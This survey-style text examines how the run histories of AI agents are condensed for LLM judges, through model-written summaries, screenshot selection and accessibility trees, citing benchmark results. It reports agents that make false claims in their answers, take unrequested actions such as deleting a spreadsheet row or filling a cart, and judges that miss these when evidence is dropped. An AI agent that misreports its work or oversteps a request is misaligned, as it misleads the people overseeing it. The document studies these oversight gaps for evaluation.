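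A summary can lose the order and causes of events even when it includes every event. "The agent imported the records and corrected the date format" doesn't show which happened first, and only a correction before the import would have prevented the two rows from being rejected. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a summary of a model's reasoning may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect.

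Finally, a model may write something false in its summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced failures of agents that worked from running summaries. In one task, the user asked for the total they had sent to their roommates. The summary gave $531.00 for one roommate, which didn't match the transactions, and the agent used that figure in its answer.

In another case, a user asked an agent to copy yesterday's habit log for today, but said they had not meditated today. The log recorded each habit as a yes or a no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". The summary described the request as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line. This kind of error could be worse for a judge than for the agent, because a judge that reads the rewritten request will mark the deletion as correct.

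### Summarizing without the judging question

A model can't reliably keep the right details if it isn't given the question the judge will have to decide. *KVMem* (2026) points out that two different histories can produce the same summary, and that whether the lost difference matters depends on a later question. For example, an import with no rejected rows and an import with two could both become "imported the customer records". That summary is good enough for a judge deciding whether the agent used the right database, but useless for one deciding whether every row arrived. A longer summary reduces the risk but saves less space.

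The obvious remedy is to give the summarizing model the task and the criteria for success. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which examines how agents lose secondary instructions, tests a similar change. Its general prompt asks for the current state, the next steps and what the agent has learned, and a variant adds one instruction to preserve the user's side constraints. For the import task, a developer could ask the model how many rows the tool rejected and at which step, if any, the agent compared the database with the file. If the agent never made that comparison, the model would have to report that, which a general summary rarely does.

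Criteria only help with faults that someone thought of in advance. In the expenses example, the criteria might be a total in B14 and a PDF in the Reports folder. A summary written around those two points could easily omit the deleted taxi fare. Always asking for a list of everything the agent created, changed, deleted or sent would cover more side effects, but it would make the summary longer.

The summarizing model should also report evidence and leave the conclusions to the judge, because the judge can't check a verdict like "Criterion 2 met". Nobody seems to have measured how much more accurate a judge of agent runs becomes when the summarizing model is given the judge's criteria.

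### How much of a summary comes from the record?

Min and Chen provide the most detailed count. They had GPT-5.6 Luna attempt 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The same model summarized the history using the compaction prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source agent, producing 667 summaries with 26,881 short entries in total. Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, estimated the probability that each entry contained information from a tool output or the previous summary. Min and Chen counted entries that scored below 0.5 as unsupported.

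| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |
| All | 26,881 | 17.9% |

By this count, 82.1% of the entries had a source. About 61% of the unsupported entries are in the last two sections, partly because a plan for the next step usually isn't in any tool output. The user's instruction also didn't count as a source, because the agent could still read it separately, so entries that only repeated it were counted as unsupported.

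A judge can learn what happened without the agent's plans for the next step. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from agent software, and 21 of them include a request for decisions or next steps. A developer who reuses one of those 21 to prepare runs for a judge is requesting the least reliable part of the summary.

Jev was validated on a sample of 300 entries, half decisions and half to-dos. Language models labeled whether each entry had a source and whether it was correct, meaning that an agent could follow it without failing one of the task's checks. Two independent rounds of labeling agreed on the source label for 98.7% of entries. Of the entries that Jev scored as supported, 96.9% were actually supported, but Jev found only 64.2% of all supported entries.

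Those percentages imply that about 246 of the 300 entries had a source. Jev scored about 137 as unsupported, but about 88 of those had a source. So the table substantially overstates how many entries are unsupported, at least for decisions and to-dos. Min and Chen call their unsupported shares upper bounds.

Entries with a source were only slightly more likely to be correct than entries without one (92.2% versus 90.6%). An entry can cite a real tool output but state the wrong conclusion from it, and a sensible plan may have no source.

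Models were also better at recognizing a source than at recognizing a correct entry. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Jev's AUROC was 0.905 for sources and 0.733 for correctness, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.792 and 0.639. The correctness figures are imprecise because only 24 entries were incorrect.

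A source check can therefore remove many invented claims from a summary before a judge reads it. It can't confirm that the summary supports the right verdict, and it can't detect a missing fact, because it examines only what the model wrote.

### Evidence from agents that compress their own history

Most measurements of summaries come from agents that have to keep working with a shortened history, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. A judge needs to know what steps the agent took, while a working agent needs to know the current state of its task and can reopen a file it has forgotten. A direct judge can't go back to steps the summary left out.

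Lindenbauer and colleagues compared a running summary with a much simpler method on 500 software issues. The simpler method keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces tool outputs older than ten steps with a short marker. The table shows the percentage of issues solved.

| Agent's model | Full history | Old outputs omitted | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
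| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 | 54.8 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 | 36.4 | 31.4 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three to four points, so the two methods are hard to tell apart except in the last row, where omitting old outputs did better. Both cut costs by about half in four of the five setups. Summarizing evidently wasn't worth the extra effort for these agents, but tool outputs make up an unusually large part of coding runs, which favors omitting them.

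Runs with summaries also tended to be longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking took 52 steps on average with summaries and 44 with old outputs omitted. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that the summaries hid signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop. If so, summaries are a problem for judges too, because judging a run depends even more on seeing those signs.

When Sheshanarayana and Goli replaced an earlier part of the history with a marker, judges lost a fifth of their correct verdicts. We therefore shouldn't assume that a judge can also do without old outputs.

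In Min and Chen's tests, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 78.6% of AppWorld test tasks in all three attempts when it had the full history. That fell to 64.3% with running summaries, then rose to 73.2% when Jev removed unsupported entries. But on a set of office tasks, another model did slightly better with summaries (74.7%) than with the full history (72.6%). The test forced compaction after only 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, far earlier than a developer would normally need it.

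In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on simple synthetic tasks, such as tracking account balances through up to 32 operations. The agent had either its full history or only a carried-over state and the most recent part of the history. As the number of operations grew, success declined faster with the shortened history. Each doubling multiplied the odds of success by about 0.50 with the shortened history and 0.64 with the full one (slopes of −0.69 and −0.44 on a log-odds scale).

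One possible explanation is that a mistake in the carried-over state affects every later step, with no original left to correct it from. A running summary for a judge has the same weakness. However, these histories were already short, so the agents had little to gain from cutting them, and several of the models date from 2024.

### The same judge on summaries and on the record

Few studies directly compare summaries with full records. Phan and colleagues, for instance, suggest summarizing the longest outputs but didn't test it. The closest comparison is in *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), where judges decided whether individual actions by security agents exceeded what the user had allowed. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.639 with summarized tool outputs and 0.656 with the full record, but some other judges did better with the summaries.

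That small gap doesn't prove the summaries kept everything important. The same judge scored 0.637 with only the user's request and the list of actions, so the tool outputs hardly mattered for this question. The full record also included the agent's reasoning, which the summarized version left out. A fair test would need runs whose verdict depends on the tool outputs.

In a different kind of task, summaries were nearly useless. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly improve a *harness*, the program that decides what another model stores and reads. To do this well, the agent had to work out why earlier versions failed. The harnesses were for classifying text, and the table gives their accuracy.

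| What the agent had | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| The same, plus model-written summaries of the runs | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Earlier code, scores and the raw records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Lee and colleagues argue that compressed feedback often removes the information needed to trace a failure back to an earlier choice. The agent in their work could also search the raw records freely, so part of the advantage may come from searching. The agent produced programs rather than verdicts, but a judge that has to find the cause of a failure faces a similar problem.

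What is lost probably also depends on the judge. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Algaba et al., 2026) tested how much reasoning summaries and full reasoning help a model predict whether an answer is correct. The benefit varied substantially with the model's strength and with whether it could also see the prompt.

### Making summaries safer

Some parts of a run shouldn't be summarized by a model. A program can copy the user's messages, the list of actions and any exit codes word for word into the judge's input, so the model summarizes only the long observations. This keeps the model from rewriting the user's instructions, and the complete list of actions lets the judge notice a missing check.

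The judge should also receive the final result unchanged. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) found that a coding agent's final patch was the most direct evidence of success or failure, while summaries of the run mostly captured the steps the agent took.

The developer can require the model to support each statement it writes with a step number and a short quotation. "Import finished (step 14: '2 rejected, code E41')" takes up little more space than a paraphrase, and a program can check that the quoted words appear in that step. The prompt in *AgentHER* (2026) is stricter and allows only facts that the observations show directly. A judge also needs the agent's claims, because a false claim can be a reason to fail the run, but the summary should label them as claims.

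A second model can then compare the summary with the record, but the developer has to ask it about omissions as well as invented claims. *MEMOIR* (2026) checks only for invented claims, so a summary that leaves out the rejected rows would pass. *Compress-Distill* (2026) scores coverage separately, but it treats false starts as safe to omit because its purpose is to produce training examples of good reasoning. A judge may need to see the false starts, since the agent could have deleted a file during one of them.

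The checker should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the summary. When Min and Chen gave each checker the same requests five times, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer on 8.6% of entries in its own summaries, compared with 2.1% for Jev. In three of four setups, agents were also less reliable when the summarizing model did the checking than when there was no checking.

None of this helps if the original steps are gone. When an agent compacts its own history, its later requests contain the summary in place of the earlier steps, so a developer who logs only the latest request will lose those steps. Saving each step as it happens avoids this. A judge with tools can then open any step, and for a judge without tools, a program can attach the full text of every step that the summary cites as decisive. The judge still won't read a step that the summary omits unless it has some other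 reason to look for it.

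## Which screenshots should the judge see?

A model can condense a long tool output into a few lines. But most of the judge's input for a desktop run is images, so a developer has to shorten it mostly by choosing which screenshots to drop.

The simplest rules choose screenshots by their position in the run. *SoftwareGym* (2026), a project that trains desktop agents, uses two judges to pick its training examples. One judges the outcome from at most the last five steps, and the other judges the process from up to ten screenshots spaced evenly over the run. In a 250-step run, ten screenshots cover one step in 25, so a mistake visible on screen for three steps has about a 12% chance of appearing in any of them.

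Other systems choose by content. They give the final judge only the key screenshots, those that a model has scored as relevant.

### Do the extra screenshots do any harm?

If the whole run fits in the context window, dropping screenshots improves accuracy only if the extra ones distract the judge. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by always including the screenshot that decided the verdict and adding more and more screenshots from the same run. The judge's F1 score fell as the number of added screenshots grew, but it didn't fall when the added images were random noise that took up the same number of tokens.

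So the harm seems to come from similar, plausible screens rather than from length alone, whereas length alone did harm in some of the text experiments. But the experiment always included the decisive screenshot. A real selector can drop it, and the judge then has no way to recover.

### WebJudge gives each screenshot one score

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced WebJudge, which many later projects have copied. It works in three steps.

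1. A model reads the task and lists its *key points*, the requirements that the task states explicitly. The prompt forbids adding anything unstated.
2. A model looks at each screenshot in a separate request, along with the task and the key points. It describes the screen and scores it from 1 to 5 for whether it shows steps or evidence that the task depends on. WebJudge keeps every screenshot that scores 3 or more.
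3. The judge gets the task, the key points, the full list of actions, and the kept screenshots with the reasons for their scores. It answers "success" or "failure".

One of their tasks asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price. OpenAI's Operator agent set the range to 2001 to 2012. A screenshot of the year filter would probably score 4 or 5, and a screenshot of the site's home page would probably score 1. Under the verdict prompt, a range that is too wide counts as a failure.

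WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues left it out because some agents don't write one and because the answers often contained invented claims.

Selecting screenshots this way increases the number of images that models read, because a model scores every screenshot and the judge then reads the kept ones again. If WebJudge kept 20 screenshots from a 55-step run, the models would read 75 images. The largest single request gets smaller, though, and a cheap model can do the scoring. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for that job, which leaves only two requests per run for the expensive model.

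### How often does WebJudge agree with people?

Xue and colleagues tested the judges on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Six agents attempted the tasks, and at least two people labeled each run. The table gives the judges' average agreement with the human labels. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the table is useful for comparing designs but is little help in estimating how accurate a current judge would be.

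| Judge | What it reads | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Last screenshot, actions, agent's answer | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager's judge | All screenshots, agent's answer | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | Key screenshots, actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| WebJudge with the 7B selector | Key screenshots, actions | not reported | 87.0% |

The agents succeeded on 39% of the tasks on average, so a judge that always answered "failure" would agree with people about 61% of the time.

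WebJudge's advantage was larger on long runs. Operator often took more than 100 screenshots, and on its runs the two older judges' agreement fell significantly as steps increased. WebJudge's agreement stayed relatively high even at 80 steps. Xue and colleagues explain that WebVoyager's judge was given too many images and that Pan and colleagues' judge missed everything before the last screen.

Some of the WebVoyager judge's decline may come from false claims it accepted in the agents' answers, and not from the number of images. Xue and colleagues found that the judge passed too many runs for this reason. A judge with that fault will look worst on the longest runs, which were mostly failures because Operator's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones.

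WebJudge also differs from WebVoyager's judge in more than screenshot selection. It has the list of actions, the key points and a set of strict rules about filters, and it ignores the agent's answer. The paper doesn't test the WebJudge prompt with all the screenshots, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributes.

Its last row comes closest, since the 7B model replaced only the scoring step there, while o4-mini still wrote the key points and gave the verdict. Agreement rose from 85.7% to 87.0%. On the three agents whose runs weren't in the 7B model's training data, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points. These differences are slight, but they suggest that a small model can select screenshots about as well as a much stronger one.

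WebJudge can also be too strict. On five other web benchmarks, the version with o4-mini passed only 47.8% of the successful runs. With GPT-4o it passed 71.2%, but a larger share of the runs it passed were failures.

Agreement was similar in a more recent test. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared a WebJudge-style judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with human labels on 150 runs. The judge matched the human label on 129 runs (86.0%), with 7 false positives and 14 false negatives. The paper reports these errors as shares of all runs (4.7% and 9.3%). If about half of the runs were successes, the false positive rate as defined here would be about 9% and the false negative rate about 19%.

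OSU NLP, the university group that runs the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for WebJudge's verdicts and human evaluation. That seems sensible, because a 14% error rate is larger than the gap between many pairs of agents.

### How many screenshots does WebJudge keep?

Sources disagree on the maximum number of screenshots. Xue and colleagues give the threshold of 3 but mention no upper limit. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says the official version keeps at most 50. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 5 in a table but about 30 to 50 in the text.

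*FocusMem* gives the most specific description, and it fits the range of 30 to 50, so the figure of five is probably a mistake or a setting from another version. Fifty full-size screenshots take about 122,000 tokens under OpenAI's formula, ten times as many as five. An average OSWorld-Pro run has only 55 screenshots, so with a limit of fifty, WebJudge's "key screenshot identification" step could pass nearly the whole run to the judge.

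Agents in the *FocusMem* experiments could take at most 15 steps, so WebJudge's screenshot limit never applied. Anyone who uses WebJudge on longer runs should check in the code how many screenshots it keeps and which ones it drops when too many qualify. If it drops the latest ones, the judge might not see the outcome.

### One score for each criterion

Even without a limit, an overall score can let a requirement that fills many screens crowd out one that appears only once, in a small checkbox.

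The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built mainly at Microsoft, scores every screenshot separately for every requirement. It first writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, from the task alone. In early versions, the model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single request, and it tended to invent criteria that matched whatever the agent had done.

A model then looks at each screenshot once and scores it against all the criteria. The scores form a *relevance matrix*, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the *k* screenshots with the highest scores.

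Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest refundable hotel room for certain dates and save the hotel to a list called Trip. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Screenshot | Room is refundable | Room is the cheapest | Hotel is in the Trip list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Filter panel with "free cancellation" ticked | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2. Results sorted by price | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
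| 3. Hotel page with the price | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Hotel page with the "save to" menu open | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| 5. Trip list with the hotel and its price | 0 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

If the judge can see only three images, ranking the screenshots by total score keeps 5, 4 and 2, and so does ranking them by their single best score. Both rankings drop screenshot 1, the only good evidence that the room is refundable. Picking the best screenshot for each criterion keeps 1, 2 and 5, which together cover every requirement. This drops screenshot 4, but that one shows only a menu on the way to the result in screenshot 5.

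When two screenshots tie, the verifier picks the later one, because it probably shows the current state. If a criterion has a screenshot scoring above 7, the verifier also drops earlier ones scoring below 5. Both rules work well when a later screen replaces an earlier one, such as a cart before and after the agent corrects the quantity. They are riskier when the evidence is a difference between two screens. In the expenses example, a late screenshot with the formula and the total would score well for "adds up the March travel costs". The early one with five rows might not, and without it the judge can't tell that a row is gone.

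Rosset and colleagues describe a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria. The verifier kept up to five screenshots for each criterion, which left only ten different screenshots. Judging the run took 65 requests, 47 of them for the matrix.

The verifier next extracts evidence from each selected screenshot. It scores the rubric twice, once using only the agent's actions and text and once with the visual evidence added, because a difference between the scores can indicate a false claim. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, but the research abstract on its screen gave 2.8%. The verifier then uses one request to check for side effects and another to judge whether the user would consider the task done.

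### Error rates of the three judges

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with WebJudge and WebVoyager's judge on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their annotators labeled 140 runs on WebTailBench tasks, and annotators from the company Browserbase labeled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web tasks. The table compares the judges' verdicts with the human labels for each run's outcome.

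| Judge | 140 runs: kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate | 106 runs: kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
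| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed run, which makes it attractive for choosing training examples. But it also rejected almost a third of the successful runs. The published rates imply that 81 of the 140 runs were successes, and the verifier passed only about 55 of them. Measured with the verifier, the agent's success rate on those tasks would be about 40%, while human labels put it at 58%.

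The Universal Verifier's lead on the 106 runs depends on the measure. Its balanced accuracy was 80.5%, compared with 77% for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2. The gap in kappa is wider because about five out of six of these runs were failures, on which the verifier makes few mistakes. Only about 17 runs were successes, so the difference between false negative rates of 18% and 31% is two or three runs.

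WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o passed about half of the failed runs, compared with about 17% estimated from its original test in 2024. It did much better with GPT-5.2, so the model caused much of the weakness. Many published success rates still rely on the GPT-4o version. On 594 of WebVoyager's own tasks, that version passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. The true success rate may be between those figures, because the verifier fails many good runs.

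The table may overstate how well the Universal Verifier performs, for two reasons. First, its designer used the 140 runs to improve it over 32 rounds of changes, while the other judges kept their original prompts. Second, the labels for the 106 runs aren't independent of the verifier. The annotators first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The table uses the labels they settled on afterward.

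Before the annotators saw the verifier's output, its kappa with them was only 0.39, and it marked as failures 62% of the runs they considered successful. The kappa between two annotators was 0.57. The claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for labels given after the annotators saw its output.

Of the 34 outcome judgments that annotators changed, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly right. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest used Porsche 911 that met several conditions, and an annotator initially passed the run because the agent had set the filters correctly. The verifier flagged a cheaper car visible in the results. Other annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the numbers don't distinguish deference from correction.

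### Does the selection explain the gain?

Rosset and colleagues concluded that their verifier's advantage comes from how it scores screenshots, because the older judges' kappa improved only modestly or fell when they were given GPT-5.2.

That test rules out the model as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of screenshot selection. The Universal Verifier also has a rubric, two rounds of scoring, a search for side effects and a separate decision on the outcome, which the other judges lack. Rosset and colleagues credit good rubric design alone with roughly half of the improvement in kappa during development. In their appendix, they attribute the verifier's advantage to the rubric, the two rounds of scoring and the structured check of the outcome, and don't mention screenshot selection.

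The experiments in the appendix vary which model writes the rubric and which one scores it, but none removes the relevance matrix or replaces it with all the screenshots. They do confirm that the system as a whole helps. With o4-mini at every step, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.59 on the 140 runs, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge using the same model. With GPT-4o, the verifier had 0.53 and WebVoyager's judge had 0.31. But the verifier's false positive rate with GPT-4o was 36%, so its near-zero rate also depends on the stronger model.

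WebJudge selects screenshots, while WebVoyager's judge reads all of them, or the last 30 if there are too many. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's judge had a higher kappa than WebJudge on both sets of runs. This isn't a clean test of selection either, because only WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's answer, and many of these tasks ask for information that the agent has to report. Still, the table gives little support for the claim that selecting screenshots makes a judge better.

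Kappa also varies by chance. When Rosset and colleagues ran the verifier repeatedly with identical prompts, kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, because the model writes a somewhat different rubric each time. Detecting an effect of a few hundredths would take many more than 140 runs.

The missing test would be fairly simple. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks, already judges each rubric criterion in a separate request with every screenshot from the run. A developer could use the same rubric and model to compare this with showing only the top *k* screenshots for each criterion. Evenly spaced screenshots should be a third condition, since a selector that does no better than even spacing isn't worth using.

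Based on the existing evidence, I think separate criteria help, and removing similar screenshots probably helps a judge that has trouble with many images.

 The evidence for dropping images from a judge that handles them well is much thinner.

### Choosing steps instead of single images

WebJudge and the Universal Verifier score each screenshot in isolation, so the scoring model has no access to what was on the screen a moment earlier. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) selects steps instead and divides the work among four agents, all language models with different instructions.

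- The *selector* reads the run and picks milestones, the intermediate results that the task requires. For each one it names a step, the change that should be visible there, and why the task needs it.
- The *verifier* checks each milestone using the action and the screenshots from just before and just after it.
- The *reviewer* looks for gaps, such as a requirement without a milestone, a check that is too lenient, or an action that conflicts with the user's goal. The selector and verifier then revise their work.
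- The *judge* reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

A pair of screenshots can show a change that neither shows alone. If the selector or the reviewer picked step 2 of the expenses run, the verifier would see five rows before the action and four after it. But neither would pick that step unless it already looked suspicious.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 1,409 runs from phones, desktops and the web, about half of them successful. Averaged over eight models, its accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 73.9% for a judge given only the last two screenshots. Its accuracy was also 18.8 points higher than that of a judge that checks screenshots one at a time until one seems to meet the goal. That kind of judge will pass a failed run if it wrongly accepts a single screenshot.

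Much of the 7.7-point gain comes from GPT-5-mini. When it saw only the last two screenshots, it passed almost no runs and found only 2.9% of the successes. If it reached the average accuracy under OS-Themis, it would account for 3.8 of the 7.7 points. The main comparison also didn't include a judge that saw all the screenshots, so it shows that OS-Themis beats judging from the last two, but not whether it beats judging from the full run.

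SeekJudge, which Wan and colleagues built after their padding experiment, chooses images later, once it has turned the run into a text timeline. A model reads the timeline and asks questions about one screenshot at a time, for at most eight rounds. On 278 difficult runs, these questions raised the F1 score for the verdict from 72.6 with the timeline alone to 74.9, a small gain for a test of this size. The score for finding faulty steps rose more, from 38.7 to 45.7, so looking at selected images seems to help more with locating a mistake than with noticing that the run failed. Lù and colleagues go further and let the judge open any screenshot with tools.

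SeekJudge's requests also stay small. For a run with 52 images, its largest request had about 12,000 tokens, compared with about 48,000 for OS-Themis.

### Actions that nobody requested

All these selectors choose screenshots based on what the user asked for, so they can miss side effects, as a summary written around the task's criteria can. In the expenses example, WebJudge's prompt rules out a key point such as "no rows deleted" because the user never mentioned it. WebJudge might still keep the screenshots from steps 1 and 2, since they show travel costs. In a longer run, it would probably give a screenshot of an unwanted change in an unrelated window a score of 1 and drop it, leaving the list of actions as the only evidence of the change.

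Some unrequested actions look like progress. In their work on VeriCUA, Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. Two other judges passed the run. Each recording screen is relevant to the task and looks correct, and the only problem is that there are three. A selector that keeps only the best screenshot for "records a video" would hide the mistake.

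The Universal Verifier searches separately for side effects to catch such cases. Rosset and colleagues show a run in which the user wanted to compare shipping costs for a car part and the agent put the part in the shopping cart. The rubric was about comparing prices and delivery times, so no criterion covered adding the part to the cart.

We don't know how many side effects this search misses. The verifier flagged about 10 per 1,000 Fara-7B runs on WebTailBench and 7 per 1,000 on Online-Mind2Web. At those rates, the 140 and 106 labeled runs would contain about two in total, so the verifier's good overall results are almost no evidence of how well it finds side effects. If the search works from screenshots chosen for other criteria, it can find only the side effects that happen to appear in them.

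A developer could add a standing criterion to every rubric, such as "the agent changed, deleted, bought or sent something that the user didn't request", which would give it a column in the relevance matrix. Scoring one image at a time would catch a full shopping cart but not a missing row, because a missing row is visible only when two screens are compared. To catch missing rows, the program could select screenshots by type of action, as with text logs, and always keep the ones from before and after a deletion or payment.

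Another option is to describe each action's effect. *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) prompts a model to list the on-screen clues related to the task and to give a neutral description of what the action did. A deleted row might not count as a clue about the task, but the description should include it.

### Things that never happened

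A step that the agent skipped doesn't appear in any screenshot. Rosset and colleagues give the example of an agent that had to find the highest-ranked hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference. The conference has two divisions, and the agent looked at the standings of only one. Its screenshots of those standings would score well for relevance, and its answer matches them. The judge has to notice that the other division's standings are missing.

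With a selection, as with a summary, the judge can't tell whether the agent skipped the other division or the selector dropped it. The same problem affects claims that something doesn't exist. An agent may correctly report that a restaurant has no online booking, and the Universal Verifier accepts this if no page in the run showed a booking option, but a judge with five selected pages can't confirm that the other pages didn't show one.

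When a screenshot is missing, the judge's instructions determine which error it makes. WebJudge's prompt tells the judge to count a filter as applied only if it can see the filter's effect, so a dropped screenshot can make the judge fail a good run. The prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instead tells the judge to treat screenshots as secondary evidence and not to assume a failure just because they don't clearly show a completed operation. That is reasonable there because the judge also reads every action and tool output, and is told not to accept a claim that appears only in the agent's final message. If the judge had only a few screenshots and a log of click coordinates, the same instruction would lead it to pass runs that skipped steps.

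The relevance matrix can help identify missing steps because the scoring model scores every screenshot. If the highest score in a requirement's column is 2, probably no screenshot in the run shows that requirement. Passing only the top *k* screenshots to the judge, without their scores, hides this because the judge gets *k* images either way. A developer could also include each requirement's highest score and the number of screenshots that the selector examined and dropped. This would show the judge when the selector had searched the whole run for a requirement and found nothing.

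Even then, a low score doesn't prove that the agent skipped the step, since some results never appear on the screen. Wu and colleagues reviewed several disagreements between visual checks and checks of the software itself. In some, the deciding evidence was in a file, a terminal's output or an application's internal state, and the screenshots led to the wrong verdict. A requirement with no good screenshot is a reason to check the file or the application, if it is still available, before failing the run.

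## Can captions, page text or smaller images replace the screenshots?

A developer can replace every screenshot with a caption, the page's text or a smaller image instead of dropping some screenshots. The judge then gets a record of every step, but each record loses detail.

Suppose a user asks an agent to change an employee's surname to "Andersson" in a staff directory and tick a box labeled "Keep old email address". The agent types "Anderson", with one s, leaves the box empty and saves the form. In a 1920×1080 screenshot, a letter might be 7 pixels wide and the box 13, so a good vision model could catch both mistakes. The table shows what could happen to the evidence of these mistakes in six substitutes for the screenshot.

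| Substitute | What the judge gets | Misspelt name | Empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption by a vision model | "An employee form with the surname filled in" | Lost | Lost |
| Accessibility tree | "Surname: text field, Anderson. Keep old email address: checkbox, not checked" | Kept | Kept |
| Description of the change | "The surname changed to Anderson" | Kept, if the model copies the spelling exactly | Lost, because the box didn't change |
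| Quarter-size image (960×540) | Letters 3 or 4 pixels wide, a box 6 or 7 pixels wide | Easy to misread | Probably visible |
| Four frames merged into one | The same small letters and box, beside three other screens | Easy to misread | Probably visible |
| Video without repeated parts | The parts of each screen that changed, at full size | Kept | Visible only in an earlier frame |

An *accessibility tree* lists a page's elements as structured text, giving each one's type, label and state. Screen readers use it to read pages aloud. The tree keeps exact spellings but drops pictures, colors and most of the layout. Its quality also depends on how well the developer built the page. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) lists missing labels and unlabeled controls as known problems. Without its label, the box in the example would appear only as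 an unnamed, unchecked checkbox.

A caption could record both of the agent's mistakes if the developer asked the vision model for exact names and the state of every box. The action log also helps because it contains the word the agent typed. But the log has no entry for the box, so the judge would have to notice that the agent never clicked it.

Page text doesn't always use fewer tokens than a screenshot. At four characters per token, a 12,000-character page tree takes about 3,000 tokens, more than a full-size screenshot takes under OpenAI's formula.

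### Captions and page text on the same web runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of these substitutes. The team collected 1,302 runs by four web agents, and six experts labeled each run for success, side effects and repetition. The team tested the judges on 1,106 of these runs, 295 of which the experts had labeled successful.

The table reports *precision*, the share of runs a judge passed that actually succeeded. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed, or 100% minus the false negative rate. The false positive rates are calculated from the other figures.

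| Judge's model | What it read of the screen | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Pan and colleagues' judge | Final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, Pan and colleagues' judge | Caption of the final screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | Final accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 12% |
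| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Final accessibility tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Final screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Final accessibility tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 | Final accessibility tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3, NNetNav's judge | Descriptions of every change | 52.5% | 82.4% | 27% |

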